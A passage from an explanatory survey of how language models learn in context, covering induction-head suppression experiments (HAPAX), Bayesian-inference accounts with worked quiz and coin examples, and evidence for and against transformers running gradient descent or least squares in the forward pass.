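A larger pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models gave a similar result. HAPAX scored 25.2% in the ordinary test, and the normal model scored 23.0%. With the answer kept out, HAPAX did better on all 29 tasks where the two models' scores differed significantly.

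### Stricter suppression and the matching that survived

HAPAX still rewards some copying because it treats near-identical tokens as different. For example, "National" with a space in front is a separate token from "National" without one. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a stricter version that also excluded a token from the loss when it and the token before it had embeddings similar to those of an earlier pair. This removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss and cut accuracy at repeating random tokens by 89%.

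The stricter model did worse than the normal one on most abstractive tasks in the ordinary test, averaging 10.9%. When the answer was kept out, it averaged 12.8% and did better on 16 of the 26 tasks that differed significantly. It almost matched the normal model on capitals (29.1%) and beat it on translation (7.9%). The lower averages could mean that some abstractive tasks depend on copying. But the stricter rule also discarded many tokens that copying could not have predicted, so the model had less to learn from.

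Neither version eliminated prefix matching. One HAPAX head scored above 0.8 for prefix matching at some point in training, compared with 12 in the normal model, and the behaviour developed gradually over about 1,800 steps rather than suddenly. Training may produce previous-token heads for another reason, such as joining the pieces of a word. Once these heads exist, later heads may do slight prefix matching by chance, as the earlier patching experiment suggested. Two of the three strongest prefix-matching heads in the HAPAX model had already responded to the patch before any training, so part of their behaviour may come from their random starting weights.

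Suppressing induction heads directly was harder than removing the reward for copying. When the researchers penalised their attention pattern, the model still learned to copy by reading from a neighbouring position. In a smaller model, the researchers reset every head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3, and the model formed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

### What the in-context learning score measures

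Olsson and colleagues' argument depends on the in-context learning score as well as on induction heads. In HAPAX training, that score and performance on abstractive tasks moved in opposite directions. With the sign reversed so that higher means more in-context learning, the normal model's score in two further runs rose to 0.45 nats by step 1,600, or roughly 3.4 billion tokens, which is within the window that Olsson and colleagues identified. HAPAX's score stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, while its accuracy on abstractive tasks rose.

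We would expect a negative score from a model that gets no credit for predicting repetition. The 500th token is more likely than the 50th to repeat something earlier in the text, so a model that is bad at predicting repetition does worse later on. The researchers also recalculated the score using only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be copied from an earlier match. The normal model's sudden jump disappeared, and its score no longer clearly differed from HAPAX's.

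Yin and Steinhardt reached a similar conclusion by ablation. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the score more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. Removing function vector heads had the larger effect on accuracy in tasks with examples. They recommend calling the score "token-loss difference" to avoid confusion.

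The score is still a valid measure of what Olsson and colleagues set out to study. Predicting a name because it appeared earlier is in-context learning, and nearly a third of tokens in this training text completed a pair that had already occurred. HAPAX also strengthens part of the 2022 argument with causal evidence, in models with a billion parameters or more, that the jump in the score depends on learning to copy. But the jump shouldn't be treated as the point at which a model learns to use examples in general.

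### Necessary, sufficient or a step in development

Induction heads can be indispensable to one trained model even if another, trained differently, can learn the same task while relying on them much less. In the normal billion-parameter model, removing the two strongest previous-token heads brought accuracy close to zero. The same ablation did less damage to HAPAX, and less still to the stricter version. The HAPAX results show that abstractive tasks do not require a sudden burst of strong induction heads, but they may still require the weak matching that remained.

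Induction heads that only copy are not enough for abstractive tasks. They may depend on other heads even for predicting sequences from repeated patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested sequences in which the next token depends on a hidden context. Some heads, called context-matching heads, carried information about which context applied. Setting their outputs to zero reduced the models' accuracy and made the induction heads attend to the right tokens less often. Removing random heads reduced accuracy much less.

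Induction heads could also develop into function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt tracked individual heads through the training of seven models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed from a function vector head into an induction head.

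Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Alternatively, function vector heads may combine induction with something else, so their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. That explanation does not fit well with the function vector heads that have low induction scores, because removing them still considerably harms performance. Some of these heads also had low induction scores throughout training, so not every function vector head begins as an induction head.

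HAPAX comes close to testing the developmental account. Function vector heads formed in the HAPAX model and remained important for abstractive tasks, although strong induction heads largely failed to develop. In the two further runs, when the answer was kept out of the examples, both the normal and the HAPAX model scored below 3% on abstractive tasks until step 3,000 and then improved together. The normal model's early burst of copying gave it no visible advantage on these tasks.

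## In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts with a degree of belief in each of several hypotheses and revises it according to how well each hypothesis predicted the evidence. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) proposes that language models do something equivalent with the examples in a prompt. The paper's account covers what a model computes, but not which attention heads compute it.

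### Hidden tasks in ordinary text

A short biography on Wikipedia usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that infers what kind of text it is processing will predict the rest better, so training favours this inference. Xie and colleagues call the hidden pattern behind a document its concept, and in a prompt the concept is the task. No biography contains the sequence "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", but the model can still use the same inference to identify the step from name to nationality and predict "Polish".

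The ideal predictor does not have to settle on one task. It averages the predictions of all tasks, weighted by how probable each task is given the prompt:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_t P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt},t)\,P(t\mid\text{prompt})\qquad P(t\mid\text{prompt})\propto P(\text{prompt}\mid t)\,P(t)$$

P(t) is the prior, which reflects how common task t was in training. P(prompt | t) is the likelihood, or how well the task predicts the prompt. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, P(t | prompt).

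If the training text is a mixture of tasks, this weighted average is the correct probability of the next token, so any model that predicts the text perfectly will match it. The model does not need to store a list of tasks or compute the average explicitly to do so.

### An example with two tasks

Suppose 90% of the quizzes in the training text are ordinary, with "yes" as the answer half the time, and the other 10% are yes-heavy, with "yes" as the answer 80% of the time. Each "yes" in a prompt is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely if the quiz is yes-heavy, so after n examples that are all "yes", the odds that it is yes-heavy are (1/9) × 1.6ⁿ.

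| Examples, all "yes" | Odds of yes-heavy | Posterior of yes-heavy | Probability that the next answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1.17 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

The yes-heavy kind becomes more probable from the fifth example. A single "no" multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which cancels almost exactly two "yes" answers. Real yes-heavy quizzes contain some "no" answers, so each example provides only about 0.19 nats of evidence on average (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two tasks), and overcoming the prior typically takes about 12 examples.

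### What the theorem assumes

Xie and colleagues proved their theorem for text from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes from step to step and determines which tokens can appear. The task sets the probabilities of moving between states. As the number of examples grows without limit, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one for the prompt's task, provided that:

- the model has learned the training distribution exactly;
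- the prompt's task is one of those in the training distribution;
- that task gives no possible prompt a probability of zero;
- the separator between examples does not strongly favour one task over another, and examples begin much as text does after a separator in training;
- the task is distinguishable from every other.

Distinguishability matters because a prompt contains jumps that are rare in training, such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and these may look like evidence for the wrong task. For examples of k tokens, the condition for every rival task θ is:

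$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)>\varepsilon_{\text{start}}+\varepsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side is the average evidence in one example for the true task θ* over θ, added up token by token. The right side limits how misleading the joins between examples can be. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet. A rival task too similar to θ* to rule out also gives similar answers, and under further assumptions the bound on the extra error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

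The researchers tested the theory on GINC, a synthetic dataset made from five hidden Markov models. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when they trained models on text from only one of the five, or on text with random transitions. In-context learning also worked in LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention heads, so the Bayesian account does not depend on induction heads. The LSTMs reached 95.8% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for a 16-layer transformer.

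The theory does not explain why transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on held-out text but different accuracy on prompts (81.2% and 84.7%). Average loss on ordinary text evidently does not determine how a model handles unusual text such as a prompt. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophy paper, makes the related point that the theorem does not establish that arbitrary natural-language prompts lead to Bayesian inference.

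### How many examples it takes

Any exact Bayesian predictor averages over tasks, giving the true task weight P(t). It therefore assigns the whole prompt at least P(t) times the probability that the true task assigns it, so its total extra loss is at most ln(1/P(t)). In the quiz example, this bound is 2.3 nats, however long the prompt is. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports a bound of the same form, log(N)/τ, for a mixture of N components and a context of length τ.

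Low average loss does not guarantee the right answer to the next question. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved a guarantee that holds for finite prompts and allows for imperfect training. The likelihood of every wrong task, relative to the true one, falls exponentially with the number of examples. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the length of each example and with the inverse of the divergence between tasks.

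The theorem's conditions are demanding, however. The divergence between tasks must exceed ln(1/(c₁c₂)), where c₂ is a lower limit on the probability of any token and c₁ is at most 1. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, c₂ cannot be more than 1/50,257, so one example has to provide over 10.8 nats of evidence on average, enough to shift the odds by a factor of about 50,000. The quiz falls far short of this threshold, although a Bayesian predictor would solve it within a few dozen examples.

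A model that does not use Bayesian inference can also make smaller errors as it sees more examples. In *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling*, Liu, Tang and Huang (2026) assume that the model picks the single set of task parameters that best fits the examples. They prove that its extra loss eventually falls in proportion to 1/n for n examples. A Bayesian predictor that has to estimate a continuous quantity, such as a coin's bias, improves at the same rate, so the two cannot be told apart from this part of the loss curve.

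### Recognising a task and learning one

A Bayesian predictor with only two kinds of quiz in its prior cannot learn a third. Suppose the answers alternate between "yes" and "no". Each yes-no pair multiplies the odds of the yes-heavy kind by 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, so the posterior moves towards ordinary quizzes. The predictor's probability of "yes" settles at 0.5, even though the pattern is obvious. GINC models had this limitation too, and failed on prompts from hidden Markov models that were not in their training data.

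Bayesian inference can also be a form of learning if the prior is broad enough. For example, the models that Edelman and colleagues trained on Markov chains recognised that each sequence was a Markov chain, but learned its new table of probabilities. Whether a model learns a new task or recognises a familiar one depends partly on how many different tasks it saw in training.

*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) extends this to a model trained only on synthetic sequences from generic random processes. Because the training data contains no real text, the model's predictions about natural language must come from the context and the very general prior it learned in training.

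### Random and flipped labels

Wrong labels can help test whether a model is identifying a task from the prompt or learning it. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews labelled positive or negative. If the reviews and the format are enough to identify the task, wrong labels should barely reduce performance. In 2022, Min and colleagues found that random labels barely affected performance. Wies and colleagues took this as evidence that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it, and their theorem also holds when the labels are random.

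In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that large models could follow flipped labels, calling positive reviews negative after seeing examples that did so, while smaller models tended to keep to the usual meanings. Llama-3-8B also used the labels in later experiments. It became much less accurate when Tang and colleagues corrupted its examples, and it learned arbitrary labels in Crosbie and Shutova's tests. The 2022 finding therefore does not hold for all language models.

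To interpret these results in Bayesian terms, suppose the usual task gives the correct label 95% of the time and a reversed task gives it 5% of the time. Each flipped label is then 19 times as likely under the reversed task, so three of them outweigh prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against that task. A model that still uses the ordinary labels after ten flipped examples must either give little weight to labels or have prior odds of more than six trillion to one against the reversed task.

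Whether random labels harm a Bayesian predictor depends on its prior. Correct and incorrect labels cancel out, so the usual task remains more probable than the reversed one. But if the prior also includes the possibility that labels are coin flips, each pair of one correct and one incorrect label is 5.3 times as likely under that hypothesis as under the usual task, and the model should soon become unsure.

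### The unknown prior

Nobody knows the prior of a real language model, because its training text does not come with a list of tasks and their frequencies. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that training also sets the balance between prior and evidence, which cannot be adjusted directly. One fair objection to the Bayesian account is that researchers can explain almost any behaviour if they choose the prior after seeing it.

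*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) avoided this problem by generating the training data from a known prior and calculating in advance what a Bayesian predictor would do. One small transformer was trained on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any bias. On coins of the first kind, a Bayesian predictor with the narrower prior should save 2.290 bits over 256 predictions relative to one with the broader prior. The first transformer saved 2.293 bits relative to the second.

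The researchers also trained a transformer on 64 tokens that each stood for a pair of symbols, with each symbol in the pair following its own Markov chain. After training, they shuffled the 64 labels, so that the two chains were no longer independent. A predictor that still assumes independence can never fully learn the shuffled source, and they predicted that its extra loss would level off at 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's extra loss was 2.309 bits and the exact Bayesian predictor's was 2.299.

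This is strong evidence because a more flexible method would eventually have learned the shuffled source. But the match depends on model size. When the pairing of symbols was hidden and changed with every sequence, two-layer transformers had an extra loss of about 0.14 bits after 1,024 tokens, compared with 0.038 for the Bayesian predictor. Eight-layer models with more training reached 0.040. The objection that the Bayesian account is too flexible therefore fails for small models whose training data is known, but still applies to explanations of large language models.

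### Order effects and the martingale test

Some predictions hold for a wide range of priors. A Bayesian predictor that treats the examples as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, gives the same answer in any order. In GINC, however, reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. A model's prediction should not change on average when it reads data it generated itself, because such data contain no new information. For example, if a coin has landed heads three times and tails once, a uniform prior gives a 4/6 probability that the next toss is heads. This probability would become 5/7 after another head and 4/7 after another tail. The average, weighted by the probability of each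 outcome, is (4/6)(5/7) + (2/6)(4/7) = 4/6, the same as before.

Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 coin flips and had them generate more. Over 25 new flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 new flips, the models fell outside it more often. On numbers from a normal distribution, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a text version about symptoms and disease. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

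The longer runs are weaker evidence, as they acknowledge, because small errors accumulate. A 1% chance of going off course at each flip becomes a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 flips. Order also matters in most text, so a Bayesian model could reasonably assign some probability to order mattering in a list of coin flips, but this defence requires another assumption about the prior.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference, but ask how much they worsen predictions. Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.6, and a model gives 0.5 for one order of the flips and 0.7 for another. The average is exactly 0.6, and using a single order adds only about 0.03 bits of log loss per prediction. With 256 examples, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss is 0.020 bits higher than a Bayesian predictor's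 on two-symbol sequences and 0.039 bits higher on four-symbol ones.

Those figures are weak evidence by themselves, because exact counting and Bayesian prediction are almost identical after 256 examples. The comparison after four examples is more informative. The model's predictions there, averaged over orders, were closer to the Bayesian ones than to exact counting by 0.13 bits for two symbols and 0.76 bits for four. But add-one smoothing fitted nearly as well, and an induction head with a start token can implement it. The evidence therefore supports sensible smoothing more than any particular Bayesian mechanism.

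Order effects can also make predictions noticeably worse. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B factual questions with passages of evidence in varying order, averaging over orders lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token. Much of the effect comes from how the model represents position. In the coin-type task, giving every example the same position numbers reduced variation between orders about 21-fold, though it slightly increased the loss.

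### What language models report about their beliefs

*BayesBench* (2026) tested models' probabilities more directly by giving them 100 coin flips and comparing their estimates with the Bayesian ones. The estimates usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50% and larger ones frequently became overconfident. Increasing model size therefore did not simply bring the estimates closer to Bayesian inference.

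In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models' beliefs over many steps, partly in invented worlds where a model classified fictional proteins from experimental results. They also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. For example, a model that gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 would pay 1.1 for a pair of bets that return at most 1. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Models that reasoned in writing calculated the correct posteriors when these had an exact formula, and with code they closely approximated harder posteriors.

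These successes do not directly support Xie and colleagues' account. A model that writes out Bayes' rule or runs a program is applying a learned method, whereas they claim that Bayesian behaviour arises from next-token prediction without explicit calculation. The failures without reasoning are more relevant but not decisive, because a model's stated belief may differ from the probabilities it uses to predict the next token.

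## In-context learning as a learning algorithm run in the forward pass

The Bayesian account describes the best prediction for a prompt, but not how a transformer could compute it. One proposal is that the transformer runs a learning algorithm on the prompt's examples during a single forward pass, the calculation that turns a prompt into a prediction. Researchers most often suggest gradient descent, which developers also use to train the transformer itself. Gradient descent measures the error on some examples, changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and repeats. In this proposal, the changing weights would belong to a small model that exists only in the transformer's activations, while the transformer's own weights stay fixed.

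### A test bed made of linear functions

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) studied linear regression because the best method for it is known. Nobody knows the best algorithm for inferring a task like "name the capital" from three examples. For each prompt, they drew 20 random weights w and listed pairs (x, y), where x is a random vector of 20 numbers and y = w·x. The model had to predict y for a new x. With one number instead of 20, a prompt might contain the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by x = 3. The answer is 6, because y = 2x fits both pairs.

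They trained a transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters on such prompts and no text. The best method for this problem is least squares, which chooses the weights that minimize the total squared error and recovers all 20 of them exactly from 20 examples. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

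The model must calculate something from the examples to get this result, because memory cannot explain it. The model saw 32 million sets of weights in training, but using the closest of them would still leave an error of about 0.2.

Other models trained in the same way learned other kinds of function. When only three of the 20 weights were non-zero, the transformer did about as well as Lasso, a regression method that favours zero weights (an error of 0.09 against 0.08 after ten examples). On small decision trees it had an error of 0.12 after 100 examples, compared with 0.62 for the standard program XGBoost. The transformer had an advantage there because it had been trained on trees of the same kind.

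### One gradient step in one attention layer

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found weights that make a single attention head perform one step of gradient descent. The squared-error loss on the prompt's examples, with the usual factor of one half, and its gradient are:

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\sum_i (w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2\qquad \nabla L(w)=\sum_i (w\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

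Starting from w = 0, a step of size η gives the new weights w₁ = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a query x_q is then:

$$w_1\cdot x_q=\sum_i (x_i\cdot x_q)\,\eta y_i$$

An attention head without the softmax has the same form. It multiplies each value by the dot product of its key and the query, then sums the results. If the key at each example is xᵢ, the query is x_q and the value is ηyᵢ, the head's output is exactly the prediction after one gradient step.

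For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and a step size of 0.1, the head computes 0.1 × (1×3×2 + 2×3×4) = 3. This corresponds to a weight of 1, halfway to the correct value of 2.

A second layer can take another step because the first layer also updates the examples. It subtracts each example's new prediction from its y, so the position that held 2 now holds 2 − 1 = 1, and the one that held 4 holds 4 − 2 = 2. These remaining errors are the targets for the second layer, which adds 0.1 × (1×3×1 + 2×3×2) = 1.5 to the prediction.

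| Layers | Error left at x = 1 | Error left at x = 2 | Implied weight | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

Depth therefore sets the number of steps. Each layer halves the error in this example, so ten layers would predict 5.994. The network stores only the remaining errors and the prediction, not the weight in the fourth column.

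A step of 0.2 would have reached 6 in one layer. But the step size is part of the transformer's trained weights, so it has to suit every prompt. If the inputs are three times as large, as in the pairs (3, 6) and (6, 12), a step of 0.1 overshoots. The prediction for 3 is 27 after one layer and −67.5 after two.

The construction also needs x and y at the same position, but an ordinary prompt puts them at separate ones, so an earlier layer has to combine them. When von Oswald and colleagues trained two-layer models on separate tokens, the models matched one gradient step instead of two. Just before their performance jumped, the first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token, which suggests it had learned to join the pairs. In a language model, where a position cannot attend to later ones, x would have to be copied forward to y's position, much as a previous-token head does.

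One gradient step can compute the same counts as a statistical induction head, apart from the scale. This happens when each x is a token, each y is the token that followed it, and every token's vector has a single 1 in its own place and zeros elsewhere. The dot product of xᵢ and x_q is then 1 when the tokens match and 0 when they differ, so the step adds up the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one.

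### Does training find this solution?

The construction shows that a transformer can run gradient descent, but not that training leads to this or that language models do it.

There is very good evidence that training a single layer without softmax produces the hand-built solution. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on prompts with ten examples and compared it with their hand-built version. The two made almost the same predictions, and their losses rose together when the researchers changed the scale of the inputs. The weights matched too. After correcting for an arbitrary rescaling, the researchers averaged the trained and hand-built weights and the loss stayed the same, which would be unlikely if the two layers used different algorithms.

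*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proved that with suitable random data, one gradient step is the best such a layer can do. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) showed that the optimum is in general a preconditioned step, according to Ott's *Context Collapse* (2025). A preconditioner is a matrix that rescales the gradient, so that the step can be longer in some directions than in others. Here, it reflects how the inputs varied in training.

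Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) worked out how the trained solution behaves on unfamiliar prompts in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. It tolerates labels that are not an exact linear function of the inputs, and a query drawn from a different distribution from the examples. It does poorly when the examples' inputs come from a different distribution from the one used in training because, as with the overshoot above, a step tuned to one range of inputs is wrong for another. Least squares would adjust, since it calculates the right scale from the prompt.

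Deeper models do better than plain gradient descent. The two-layer and five-layer models that von Oswald and colleagues trained matched a variant they call GD++, which also corrects the inputs at each step by shrinking them along the directions in which they vary most. This helps because plain gradient descent is slow when inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. To match the five-layer model, the researchers had to tune ten numbers: a step size and a correction for each layer. Averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer worked at that depth, so the evidence there is mainly that the model and GD++ make similar predictions.

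Ott found another departure in a model with two layers that share their weights, trained on two-dimensional inputs. The best solution only rescales the gradient when prompts have fewer than 15 examples, but also rotates it when they have 15 or more.

All these proofs and the closest matches are for attention without softmax. With softmax and layer normalisation, von Oswald and colleagues needed small changes to the architecture, and the match was worse. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) says it is still unclear whether results from simplified models carry over to standard transformers.

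### Faster algorithms and a choice among them

Garg and colleagues' 12-layer model cannot be taking a single plain gradient step. They compared it with a simple method that estimates w by averaging the products yᵢxᵢ. One gradient step from zero gives the same estimate apart from its scale, and the method's error was far higher than the model's. Several other algorithms might fit better.

Least squares has a direct formula, which in one dimension is Σxy/Σx², or 10/5 = 2 in the example. Attention without softmax only multiplies and adds, so division is the difficult part. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives weights that approximate the formula for simple regression.

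Newton's method offers another way to do the division. It starts with a guess m for 1/Σx² and repeatedly replaces it with m(2 − mΣx²), which needs no division. In the example Σx² is 5, and a first guess of 0.1 gives:

| Step | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| 4 | 5.63 | 5.98 |

In this example, gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, while Newton's method squares the error as a proportion of the answer (from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256). The two methods give the same results for the first two steps, so researchers need deeper models to tell them apart. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* lists a 2023 study by Fu and colleagues among the evidence that transformers imitate iterative methods such as these.

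The algorithm may also vary with the model and the data. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) proved that transformers can implement gradient descent and ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on large weights. The trained models' predictions resembled gradient descent, ridge regression or least squares, depending on the model's depth and the noise in the data. Large models approached the Bayes-optimal prediction. There were also preliminary signs that late layers encode the weights w. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction never stores w, so models that encode it would need a different circuit.

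*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai et al., 2023) constructs transformers that approximate ridge regression and least squares. The number of layers they need grows only logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks, so relatively few layers can be enough. For example, if each layer halves the error, ten layers cut it about a thousandfold.

They also showed that a transformer can choose among algorithms, for instance by picking the penalty λ that does best on held-out examples. In one dimension, ridge regression gives w = Σxy/(Σx² + λ). Fitting only the pair (1, 2) gives a weight of 2 with λ = 0 and a weight of 1 with λ = 1. On the held-out pair (2, 4), the weight of 2 correctly predicts 4, while the weight of 1 predicts 2, so the model would use λ = 0 for the query. With noisy examples, a larger penalty might predict better. The result shows that transformers can perform this selection, but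 not whether training leads them to do so.

### When prompts shift

A true implementation of least squares should work on any inputs, even ones unlike the training data. Garg and colleagues' model passed several tests of this kind. When the example inputs all had one pattern of signs and the query had another, its error after 40 examples was 0.004. But tripling the size of the inputs raised its error from 0.0006 to 0.58.

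Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, ran a harsher test. They again used 20-dimensional inputs, but trained the transformer on inputs that varied along only ten directions and tested it on inputs that varied along the other ten. Least squares works equally well in both cases, because its formula doesn't depend on the training prompts, but the transformer's error rose sharply. When the test inputs mixed familiar and unfamiliar directions, the error rose gradually with the share of unfamiliar ones.

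The transformer was also less accurate than least squares on familiar inputs. Its error was several orders of magnitude higher once a prompt contained enough examples to determine the weights. In other experiments by Liu, Grogan and colleagues (*Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*), the error levelled off at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than simple algorithms such as gradient descent. Those models even struggled to learn to multiply numbers precisely, which all the proposed algorithms require.

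Hill and colleagues conclude that neither least squares nor gradient descent explains how these transformers generalise. Their results are strong evidence against exact least squares and against gradient descent with one general-purpose step size, but weaker evidence against the learned, preconditioned step that the theory predicts. Training on ten directions does not tune the preconditioner for the other ten, so a model that does take gradient steps could fail on those too.

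Changing the labels is a better test of that version. Gradient descent from zero weights is linear in the labels, so tripling every y should triple the prediction, whatever the preconditioner, and make the squared error nine times as large. The error of Garg and colleagues' model should therefore have risen from 0.0006 to 0.0054, but tripling the weights that generate the labels raised it to 0.0278. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) tested changes in label scale on a non-linear task and also found failures where classical methods would have generalised exactly. Standard transformers seem to learn a procedure that approximates regression on prompts like those in training. Softmax and feed-forward layers are not linear, so some departure from linear scaling is unsurprising.

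Hill and colleagues also looked for a sign inside the model that its predictions might be unreliable. On familiar prompts, the residual stream before the output varied mainly along the same two directions. They used this pattern to define a region meant to contain 95% of familiar prompts. It contained 94% of new prompts of the familiar kind but only 19% of those with unfamiliar inputs, and the model tended to make larger errors on prompts that departed from the pattern.

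### Do language models use gradient descent?

When a transformer is trained only on regression problems, its training strongly favours learning regression. A language model is trained on text, where neat lists of examples are a small part of the data. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns that people who skim von Oswald and colleagues' abstract may think it explains how GPT learns from examples. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that language models use similar mechanisms, but they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

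Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the claim about language models directly. They describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, meaning that the examples act on the model as a short round of further training would. Their argument starts from attention without softmax. Write q for the query, and kᵢ and vᵢ for the key and value at each token of the examples. The examples' contribution to the output is:

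$$\sum_i (q\cdot k_i)\,v_i=q\,\Big(\sum_i k_i^{\top}v_i\Big)$$

The bracket on the right is a matrix that does not depend on the query, so attending to the examples has the same effect as adding this matrix to the layer's weights. A gradient update to a linear layer is also a sum of such products, with each input multiplied by an error signal.

The two sums have the same form. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the values are error signals, because each is the difference between a label and the current prediction. In a language model, a value could instead carry a token's identity or meaning, and the equation would still hold. The algebra therefore cannot show that a language model is reducing any loss on its examples.

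For evidence, Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with actual fine-tuning in two GPT models, on six classification tasks with up to 32 examples. To make the fine-tuning as similar as possible to in-context learning, they changed only the key and value matrices and made one update per example, in prompt order. Averaged over the tasks, the model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 55.4% without examples, 64.2% after fine-tuning and 75.5% with the examples in its prompt. Some of the gap may exist because the researchers picked the examples that worked best in the prompt, but if in-context learning were equivalent to this fine-tuning, it should not score so much higher.

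They also counted the questions that each model got wrong without examples but right after fine-tuning. With examples in the prompt, the smaller model answered 85.6% of these correctly, and the larger one 89.4%. Some of this overlap is to be expected, because a good method will solve most of the questions that a weaker one solves. On one sentiment task, the smaller model answered 91.8% of these questions correctly, slightly below its 92.7% accuracy on all questions.

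Comparing the changes inside the model is more informative. The changes that the prompt and fine-tuning made to attention outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, compared with almost zero for random changes. A cosine of 1 would mean the same direction, and 0.19 corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees. We would expect some similarity between any two changes that push a model towards the right label, so a better control would be another method that improves accuracy without gradient descent, such as inserting a task vector.

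Hill and colleagues cite *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) as a re-evaluation of the gradient-descent account. One difficulty for that account is that reordering examples or evidence changes language models' predictions, whereas a gradient step on all the examples at once adds up their contributions regardless of order. Order effects therefore rule out a single step on the summed loss, but not every form of gradient descent, because updating on one example at a time, as in Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning, generally does depend on order.

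### Context as an implicit weight update

In 2025, Dherin and colleagues gave an account of context as a weight update that does not require removing the softmax. It applies to a feed-forward layer that follows attention. Let a be the attention output for a query on its own, a′ the output for the same query after some context, and W the feed-forward layer's first weight matrix. Then:

$$\Delta W=\frac{a^{\top}(a'-a)\,W}{a\cdot a}\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad a\,(W+\Delta W)=a'\,W$$

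The layer therefore computes the same output with its usual weights and the context as it would with altered weights and no context, ignoring the skip connection that carries *a* past the layer. This identity is exact and holds for any attention layer, as long as *a* is not zero.

It shows that, for a given query, there is no sharp mathematical line between giving a layer more context and changing its weights.

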